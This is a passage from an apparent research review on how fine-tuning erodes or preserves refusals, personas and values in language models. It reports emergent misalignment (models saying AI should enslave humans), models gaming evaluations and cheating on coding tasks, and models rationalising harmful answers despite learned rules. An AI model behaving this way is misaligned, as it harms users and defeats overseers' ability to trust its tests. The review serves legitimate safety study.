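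Refusals didn't return in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The DPO-trained version of Llama complied with 67.0% of harmful requests after 100 harmless examples and 67.9% after 5,000. This result is consistent with refusal being hidden, but also with it being erased, since an erased refusal wouldn't return either. Palit and colleagues studied facts, and neither group removed the common shift from a model that had stopped refusing.

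### Short and long fine-tuning

A model that loses its refusals after fine-tuning on about 100 harmless examples usually keeps most of its general abilities and probably still distinguishes harmful requests from others. A handful of examples can make it refuse again. The loss of refusals is therefore mostly not a loss of knowledge about harm. It is still unclear whether the model also keeps a disposition to refuse, in a form that a never-aligned model would lack. Tests of relearning speed have not yet shown that refusal is more like a habit than like the memory of an episode.

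Longer runs are harder to interpret because they damage other abilities as well as refusals. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the two safety-trained copies of Llama scored 30.6% and 27.6% on MMLU, not far above guessing. Fifty safety examples brought their refusals back but raised those scores by only 2.1 and 0.5 points. In the second copy, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell by a further 10.6 points.

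Guo and colleagues do not report how often the recovered models refused harmless requests. This omission matters most after a long fine-tuning run, because a model that has lost much of its knowledge might refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Its attack success rate would be 0%, as it was before fine-tuning, but the model would not have recovered its original disposition.

The biography results suggest that hidden learning doesn't stay recoverable indefinitely. In the small transformer, removing the strongest direction of the weight changes raised recall from 12% to 57% when recall was at its lowest. After 1,200 steps, the same removal raised recall only from 29% to 37%, because by then the individual drifts were causing most of the loss.

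If refusals erode in the same way, a once-aligned model would gradually lose its advantage over a never-aligned one in relearning them. The original safety training would be gone when that advantage reached zero. The increase from 10 recovery examples to 50 does not measure this erosion, because Guo and colleagues do not report whether 10 would also have been enough after the longer run.

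## How fine-tuning changes a model's persona

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's persona in ways that are hard to predict from the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the original model rarely wrote such code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

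Betley and colleagues use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material. The second control is more informative because the model still learned to write flawed code, so the broad change must have depended on the context in which it learned to do so.

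### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many a model learns to represent in pretraining. The model learns these characters because pretraining teaches it to predict text by and about a huge range of people, fictional characters and AI systems, and it predicts a character's next words better if it represents what that character wants and how they tend to behave. On this account, training a model to give answer y to request x makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

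Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the odds are initially 99 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious. A well-meaning programmer adds an unrequested security flaw to one answer in 200, and a malicious one adds it to one in two. A single flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 100, which makes the two characters about equally likely. After a second flawed answer, the malicious character is about 100 times as likely as the well-meaning one. But if a teacher has asked for flawed code to show a class, both characters would supply it equally often, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning changes weights in small steps and doesn't perform this calculation, but Marks and colleagues expect it to push the model in the same direction.

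The account also explains inoculation prompting, which developers can use when they have to train on bad examples. They add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, which keeps the model from becoming broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

Fine-tuning can change how the Assistant behaves even without examples of its responses. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on text stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on stories about human characters can transfer those characters' traits to the Assistant. A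 model that had only learned a set of replies would probably show neither effect.

The weakness of persona selection is its flexibility, since people can usually think of some character who would behave as a fine-tuned model does. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that confirmed that 3 + 5 = 8 in its reasoning, denied it in its answer and then affirmed it again. They interpret this as a failed attempt to portray a consistent Assistant, so they don't count it as evidence against their account. They are also unsure how complete the account is, and leave open whether some of a model's goal-directed behaviour comes from something other than the characters it simulates.

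If persona selection is right, a model that becomes malicious after fine-tuning may still be able to portray a well-meaning assistant. This would resemble spurious forgetting, because the model would still have the old character but no longer play it by default.

### Traits as directions in a model's activity

A persona vector is a pattern of activity inside a model that controls a character trait, as Anthropic's *Persona vectors* explains. The model's internal state at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. To find the direction for a trait, they average the states from answers that show it, average the states from answers that don't, and subtract:

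v = mean(h | trait present) − mean(h | trait absent)

Here h is the internal state. How far a new state extends along v indicates how strongly the model is expressing the trait. Researchers can also add a multiple of the vector while the model is writing, which they call steering:

h′ = h + αv

If a positive α makes the model more flattering and a negative α makes it less flattering, the direction helps cause flattery and is not just a by-product of it.

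Researchers have applied the same method to whole characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) subtracts the average vector for many other roles from the default Assistant's vector. Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant lies at one end of the resulting axis, near helpful human professionals, and that steering a model toward the other end seems to make it forget that it is an AI assistant. The axis exists before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors for individual traits form early in pretraining and still work in the finished model.

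Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues looked for such directions in misaligned versions of GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each internal state down into a small number of active features. They trained it on the base model because they expected the important features to have formed in pretraining, according to OpenAI's account of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

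One feature became much more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers than after fine-tuning on correct ones. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced misalignment, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but less so in one trained on bad legal information. Strong steering sometimes made the text incoherent, so steering is a crude way to change a model's character. Still, the results are good evidence that emergent misalignment uses something the model learned about bad characters before fine-tuning.

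Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training. So although models might stop refusing requests only because they lose that training, the loss can't fully explain emergent misalignment.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

OpenAI's researchers took the version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 30 updates on 120 examples, it gave no misaligned answers to the test questions.

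Fast recovery is stronger evidence of storage here than it was for refusals, which a model can easily learn from scratch. The 120 examples contained only code, so they can't have taught the model what to say about the future of humanity, and it must have drawn on something it already had. But that could have been a well-meaning character from pretraining rather than the particular Assistant that OpenAI developed in post-training. Either could have produced a score of 0% for misaligned answers.

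The change in character also seems to take longer than the loss of refusals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has learned the task, so developers can teach the new skill without the misalignment by stopping early. Llama, by contrast, lost most of its refusals in 25 updates on harmless data. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and data.

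Fine-tuning can change a model's character with little effect on its knowledge. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. In one version an evil character gave the answers, and in the other the answers were simply wrong. The evil answers made the models broadly malicious but hardly affected their MMLU scores, while the wrong answers lowered those scores and produced almost no malice.

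This looks like a double dissociation between character and knowledge, similar to the contrast between patients with frontal damage and patients with amnesia. But a model trained on wrong answers may score badly because it has learned to answer wrongly, even if it still has the knowledge. Su and colleagues also counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed a clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. OpenAI's researchers, however, found emergent misalignment after training on wrong answers in many narrow subjects. For instance, after training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. How much wrong answers alone can change a model's character may depend on the model and on how researchers measure misalignment.

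### When good behaviour spreads

Narrow training can also improve a model's behaviour more broadly. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the researchers started with a version of Mistral 7B they had trained to be helpful but not safe. They fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples about either harassment or illegal acts. The copies became safer across a general set of harmful requests. They also improved on a category the researchers had removed from the training data, such as weapons when the safety examples concerned harassment.

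This might only mean that refusing one kind of request makes a model more likely to refuse others. Del Pinal and colleagues have better evidence of a change in character. They wrote the safety answers according to one of four constitutions, or sets of written principles for a model to follow. One was consequentialist, judging actions by their results, and another was deontological. A model that had learned consequentialist answers on a single topic later agreed more with consequentialist statements about ethics in general than with deontological ones. The constitution that did best after broad safety training did not always do best after narrow training, so a developer can't assume that the values that score highest on familiar requests will generalize best to new ones.

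In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, in which they rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. One of the tests used programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model trained on health conversations scored 0.400 for not cheating, and the comparison model scored 0.136.

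In a version covering many subjects, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good conduct. The improvement disappeared, so it had come from rewarding good conduct, not from the topics. The model trained on good conduct refused more often, including 2.7% of everyday requests compared with 1.5% for the comparison model. But it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

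### Predicting how far a trait will spread

A developer who fine-tunes a model on medical questions can easily measure its conduct on medical questions, but would also like to know how it will behave elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable) on one subject. They then measured how often the trait appeared on that subject and on others, and found an approximately straight-line relationship:

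Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is how often the trait appears on the training subject, and p_out is how often it appears on another. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β shows how quickly the trait spreads as the model learns it.

For each pair of subjects, all five models fell close to the same line, regardless of learning rate, amount of data or length of training. The line explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs in the main analysis. Gentler training reduced the spread mostly because the model learned less of the trait. Using LoRA or penalising large weights made little difference to the slope.

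The choice of layers did matter for unsafe advice. The slope for do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers on medical questions, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If α were −0.5 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe advice on 98% of medical questions would give it on about 78% of do-it-yourself questions with the steeper slope and 59% with the shallower one. A model that gave it on 50% of medical questions would give it on 31% of do-it-yourself questions with either slope. Training only the last layers therefore limits the spread of unsafe advice mainly when the model has learned the trait well.

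Sycophancy, by contrast, spread to new subjects almost completely, whichever layers the researchers trained. So even personality traits differ in how far they spread beyond the subject of the training. Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why the layers matter for unsafe advice. Steering had its strongest effect in the middle layers and did not reproduce the pattern.

The line is less reliable for a model the researchers have not measured. When they left one model out and predicted its results from the others, the line typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. For one pair of subjects, OLMo 3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

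### A new character or a breakdown of character

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning on insecure code damages a model's ability to portray any character consistently. They asked four large models to play various characters and fill in a questionnaire about moral values. From the answers they calculated moral susceptibility (how much the answers differ between characters) and moral robustness (how consistent the answers are when the model plays the same character repeatedly).

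Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by an average of 55% and lowered robustness by 65%. All four models moved outside the susceptibility range that earlier research had found in 13 leading models. Training on secure code left susceptibility almost unchanged and lowered robustness by less, so fine-tuning on code in general caused only part of the damage.

The answers the models gave without an assigned character, which clustered near the top of the scale, are harder to explain by persona selection. If fine-tuning on insecure code had simply selected a villain, these answers should have resembled those of the original models playing toxic characters, but they did not.

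Both accounts could be partly right, since fine-tuning could strengthen a feature associated with villains and also make the model worse at keeping to any role. The quick reversal with 120 examples suggests the damage is not deep, but OpenAI's researchers measured misaligned answers, not the ability to stay in character. Repeating Costa and Vicente's questionnaire on a re-aligned model would show whether that ability had also returned.

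### Staying in character

Companies also shape personas deliberately, through what they call character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a humorous, a loving and a malicious one. They had a larger model answer as each persona, then used DPO to train three small models to prefer those answers to their own. Each small model then wrote 12,000 conversations with itself and reflections on its character, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these.

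They tested the result in two ways. First, they told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves, using eight different instructions. A separate classifier identified the persona from the answers more often, on average, for the character-trained models than for models given the persona through an instruction or steering. Second, they had the original model, before character training, answer a question, then had the character-trained model continue after the prompt "Tell me more". The classifier scored 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma, where 1 is perfect. Without the training on reflections, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

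Maiya and colleagues describe these as tests of the "depth" of a character. The tests measure whether the character withstands pressure within a conversation while the model's weights stay fixed, so they provide no evidence about whether it would survive further fine-tuning.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two models on bad medical advice, one that had received their training in beneficial traits and one from before any of the reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

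| Test | Fall without the earlier training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health questions for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the model with the earlier training. This is some of the most encouraging evidence that a disposition can outlast conflicting training. However, the other model had received less training overall, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might have had the same effect.

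Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran a harder test by rewarding a model for breaking the rules it had learned. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. They included the last two because the original model had no such preferences, which made them easy to track. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests that came in one particular form.

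The original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests in that form rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached only 60% by then but caught up by 120 steps. Continuing to reward answers that followed the constitution on other requests held the rate to 65%. The delay was about as long in a model trained without the rule against harm, so that rule did not cause it.

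The character-trained models retained their rules. They wrote reasoning for why the rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, the reasoning was that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". Reminding the character-trained models of the constitution did not restore their refusals. They were somewhat like the frontal patients who kept choosing a deck they understood was bad.

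Other parts of the character lasted better. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, and lying hardly increased, although it had increased in the original model. The preference for America often weakened, even when the later training did not oppose it. Both preferences came from the same constitution and the same training stages, so how long ago they were learned can't explain the difference. These results come from one small model trained with LoRA, and each version of the constitution had only one training run.

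A character seems to survive best when later training doesn't reward its opposite. This applies to bad dispositions too, and some harmful behaviours that appear only under certain conditions outlast safety training. Teaching a character earlier only partly protects it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), values taught from the start of pretraining weakened under later training but remained stronger than values added afterwards.

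### What models can report about their own traits

Some fine-tuned models can describe a trait that their training data showed but never described. In 2025, Betley and others found that a model trained on examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts.

K.C. likewise knew what he was like after his accident, but he may have learned this the way he might learn about anyone else, from how he behaved and how people reacted to him. The model could not have learned about itself this way, because it was trained only on the code. Its self-description is closer to introspective computation, in which patients notice their own first impulse.

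*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this comparison. The researchers produced self-description with the smallest possible version of LoRA, in which the added grids are one number wide. Adding a single vector to the model's internal states reproduced nearly all of the effect. If one change produces both the behavior and the description, an accurate description is evidence of the disposition. But the ability was specific to each task, so a model that describes its coding accurately might misdescribe its medical advice.

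How a model describes itself may also affect how fine-tuning changes its behaviour. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing a model's descriptions of itself into harmful fine-tuning data reduced emergent misalignment about as well as other defences, and worked best when combined with inoculation prompting.

In these cases, what a model can say matches what it does, which fits the episode hypothesis better than the habit hypothesis. E.P. could choose the right object in a pair but couldn't say anything about the objects. The rule-breaking models in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment had the opposite problem, since they could cite a rule they no longer followed. Earlier research had found only a weak correlation between how models describe themselves and how people perceive them, so Maiya and colleagues avoided relying on self-reports and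 instead measured which traits a model chose to express.

### Good conduct in chat and in agentic tasks

Models increasingly work as agents, using tools and taking many steps, and a persona trained in conversation may not guide this work. After character training, and before any training against the new persona, Khursheed and colleagues' models gamed the scoring less often than the original model on short written tasks, such as composing a thank-you note. On a set of software engineering tasks that required many steps, they gamed it about as often as the original.

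Training in chat also failed to protect the models during later training. Khursheed and colleagues trained them on programming tasks that rewarded cheating and devoted about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a measure. The models cheated on new programming tasks as much as they did without those questions. On the short written tasks, they cheated only about half as often as the original model did after the same training. Anyone who tested only those written tasks would have concluded that much of the models' honesty had survived.

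General safety scores can be equally misleading. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared several models fine-tuned on records of agents at work. Their scores on tests of truthfulness, bias and dangerous knowledge fell by similar amounts, but the models differed clearly in how often they behaved harmfully as agents. Their MMLU scores did not fall.

The gap does not always appear. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model became less deceptive when using tools, although they had not trained it to behave well with them, and training on health conversations alone reduced cheating in code. According to *ClawSafety* (2026), *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization* found that agents kept their safety training after further training for helpfulness, though the balance between safety and helpfulness worked differently than in chat.

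Unlike the later training in these two cases, Khursheed and colleagues' programming tasks rewarded the opposite of good conduct. That can't be the whole explanation, because their models already gamed the software tasks as often as the original model before that training began. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that teaching the constitution through tasks with many steps might work better than using single questions. E.P. and G.P. give some reason to expect this, since both could use what they had learned only in the kind of task they had practised.

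## Values taught before post-training

If fine-tuning spared older learning, as amnesia does under Ribot's law, values taught in pretraining would outlast values added in post-training, and developers would have good reason to teach values early. But if pretrained values did last longer, the reason could be the quantity of pretraining data rather than how early the model learned them.

### The pull of the pretraining data

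Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their argument treats a model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives a text the probability p, a computer can store the text in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means better compression. A text with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything well, and it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset closely. When new data arrive, the smaller datasets suffer most:

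|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of two datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how far the new training moves the model from each. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and alignment training used 1 billion, the model would move about 10,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

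This formula doesn't depend on the order of training. The proof describes a model that fits all the datasets together, so pretraining dominates because of its size and would dominate even if it came last. Elasticity is therefore a theory about the amount of data, though it is easy to mistake for a version of Ribot's law.

To test this, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when later versions were trained on earlier versions' answers, though in the closest comparison the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. Some of the difference may only mean that the earlier versions' answers are easier to predict.

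In their other main experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe conversations. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples did better at first, but their performance then fell faster and ended up lower. The early fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

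More practice seems to have made the behaviour easier to undo, the opposite of what the habit hypothesis predicts. But Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made refusals a little harder to undo. The two results may not conflict, because their later training used harmless examples, while the film reviews and conversations directly contradicted the original lesson.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also saw fast reversals, and saw them in both directions. Models that had learned to give safe answers quickly became unsafe, and models that had become broadly misaligned recovered after a few steps on harmless data. Their explanation doesn't mention the size of the pretraining data. In its simplest form, a model's own behaviour contributes this much to the next change in its alignment:

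rebound = −P Σ aᵢ² + (1 − P) Σ bᵢ²

P is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. The aᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token among its aligned answers, and the bᵢ are the same for its other answers. A negative rebound pushes the model away from alignment. For example, if 90% of answers are aligned and the others are spread evenly over ten opening words, the rebound is −0.89 when the aligned answers all start with the same word, but only −0.08 when they are also spread evenly over ten.

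Huang and colleagues tested this prediction with four sets of safety answers, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary Alpaca examples. This fits what Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found about stock refusals.

They also ran a better test of savings than the experiments in which a few examples restored lost refusals. They taught a behaviour to base models without safety training, reversed it, and then retaught it to versions whose scores had returned close to the original level. Models relearned the behaviour faster than they had first learned it, and those with more of the original training relearned it fastest. Some trace of that training had therefore survived the loss of the behaviour. Elasticity alone does not predict this, because a model that had simply returned to its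 pretrained state would relearn at the same speed regardless of how much original training it had received. Bad behaviour also left a trace, since re-aligned models could become broadly misaligned again within a few steps.

### Teaching values early or late

If pretraining data influence models so strongly, developers could try putting the values they want into that data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only what the text said about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

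The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good action and a bad one. For example, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions and kept the rest to check whether the lessons generalised. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

| Training text | Situations covered by synthetic documents | Other situations |
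|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Little discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the first model's 45% may reflect indecision more than a leaning towards bad conduct. The 9% and 6% in the last row are much harder to explain as indecision.

All four models then received the same post-training, with over two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, and the model trained on ordinary text did so 34% of the time. The lessons evidently survived this post-training, and they also survived some further training on harmless material.

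The bad documents had no such lasting effect, though they appeared in pretraining as early as the good ones. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to correct in post-training.

The researchers also varied when they added the good documents. A model trained on them throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2% of the time after post-training. Another model, trained on them only in the final 1% of base training, did so 15.2% of the time, even though it saw about a tenth as many synthetic documents. Before post-training, adding the documents late had the larger effect. These results don't fit a simple rule that older learning is stronger.

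*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* provides a fairer test of the effect of age because its models learned the same material, in the same amount, at different times. A model guided by a constitution wrote short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. One 3-billion-parameter model learned from these reflections throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining. Both then received the same post-training.

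Here the early lessons were clearly better for values. On moral dilemmas not covered in training, the early model was better at avoiding risky choices than the late one by 19 percentage points. It led by 14 points on the harder questions about the constitution. In a pair of smaller models with a fifth as much pretraining, the leads were only about 4 and 7 points. But late lessons worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks. The models also differed in more than timing, since midtraining was the final part of pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate.

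The early values survived post-training, but how much they influenced the finished model depended on the post-training data. The advantage on the dilemmas emerged only when the post-training answers were written in the same persona as the reflections. In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model trained on the reflections still cited the missing articles about 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while a model without the reflections never cited them.

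Timing mattered a lot here but little for Tice and colleagues, and the reason is unclear. The difference may come from how closely the lessons matched the tests. Tice and colleagues produced thousands of documents for each situation in most of their questions, and a model may be able to learn such specific lessons late. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, early teaching helped most on questions further from the lessons.

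Ordinary tests can also miss differences that remain from pretraining. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models with different pretraining curricula wrote equally well-aligned text after fine-tuning on good examples, but one group still assigned higher probability to misaligned completions when the probabilities of particular completions were measured directly.

### After unrelated training

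*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested whether early values survive further training by fine-tuning its finished models on 60,000 examples of educational material about chemistry. All the models got worse at following the constitution and handling the dilemmas, but those with early lessons still did better than the rest. Early lessons did not clearly protect refusals. In one test, the models complied with about 2% of direct harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 20–60% after it.

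This contrast suggests that values can outlast refusals. The same pattern appeared when the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with refusal. The early models stayed ahead on values but lost their resistance to jailbreaks. However, the researchers tested values with multiple-choice questions and refusals with written responses. After the chemistry training, the models could no longer reliably answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to change how they scored the values tests. A preference between two given options may also be easier to preserve than a way of responding.

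The compassion for animals taught in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) was much less durable. The researchers chose this value because developers rarely train for it, which makes its effects easier to separate from those of ordinary safety training. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that linked concern for animals with good results, and another copy on a similar number of compassionate answers to questions. A judge model then scored both copies' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

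| Later training on unrelated instructions | Taught with documents | Taught with answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples, mostly because the first model's score fell. The second model's score also rose, although nothing in the later data concerned animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect it rose because the later examples were structured differently from the compassionate answers. A base model's score also rose after ordinary instruction training, so the test partly measures skill at answering questions. We therefore can't tell from the final scores exactly how much compassion either model had kept.

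The comparison between documents and answers is also uneven, because the model trained on documents saw about 5.1 million tokens concerning compassion and the model trained on answers saw only 0.19 million. There was some evidence that part of the documents' effect lasted. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after instruction training.

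Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that their results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues. They suggest that the order of training could explain the difference, because they had added their documents to a model that could already follow instructions. But in another of their experiments they began with a base model, and supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion, so the order of training can't be the whole explanation. The amount of teaching may also contribute, since Tice and colleagues used billions of tokens.

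### After a few contrary examples

Unrelated data may weaken a value by accident, but in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), some of the later data directly opposed the value. The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to ships' crews under a charter. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. Among qualifying crews, the one with the fewest voyages that year goes first, with further rules for ties. The charter never mentions cost, whereas a dispatcher who cares only about profit would choose the cheapest crew.

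One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, was midtrained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. A second copy was midtrained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. After general instruction training, each copy learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. The examples therefore showed how to answer but not which motive was correct.

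In new cases where the motives conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for the control. The profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples were consistent with either motive, so the documents determined which one each model followed.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, and the control 5%, so the lead from midtraining shrank from 53 points to 8. Midtraining now multiplied the odds of following the charter by only about 3, compared with about 15 in the original version, so the lead didn't shrink just because both scores were near zero.

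The contrary examples mattered more than their 2% share suggests. The other 98% fit both motives equally well, so every example that distinguished between them favoured profit. Once a model has learned the task, those 98% produce little loss, and the contrary examples probably account for much of the remaining gradient. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly argues that examples far from an aligned model's own predictions are especially likely to make it revert.

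Even so, 164 short contrary examples outweighed a very large number of documents. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens raised charter-following after those examples only from 13% to 17%. Examples favouring the charter also changed the profit-trained model, though less strongly. When they made up 2% of the examples, its rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. A mix in which 10% of the examples favoured each motive and the rest favoured neither removed most of the benefit of midtraining.

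Before the contrary examples, the charter-trained model also kept following the charter when the researchers made the correct crew more expensive. Afterwards, it did so much less often as the price difference grew.

Midtraining also gave limited help with rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The charter had seven rules for choosing a crew. Baines and colleagues trained models on examples that always followed the charter, but only five of the rules affected the choice in those examples. The models learned those five almost perfectly. On the other two, charter documents raised GLM's score from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. In an invented programming language, models used the undemonstrated rules less as fine-tuning went on.

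The documents worked best when they included demonstrations. In a smaller Gemma model trained on the ambiguous examples, documents containing worked cases raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the rules raised it to 37%. This weakens the hope that explaining a principle to a model will cover situations nobody can demonstrate.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. Baines and colleagues rewarded another Gemma model for correct choices in cases where both motives agreed. Without written reasoning, the charter-trained version followed the charter only 8 points more often than its control, and both mostly chose profit. With written reasoning, the charter-trained version had a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterward. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

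These results come from a few model families, mostly with one run per condition. The dispatcher's task is also much simpler than the situations that matter for safety. Baines and colleagues caution that their midtraining may not have been as good as what leading companies do privately.

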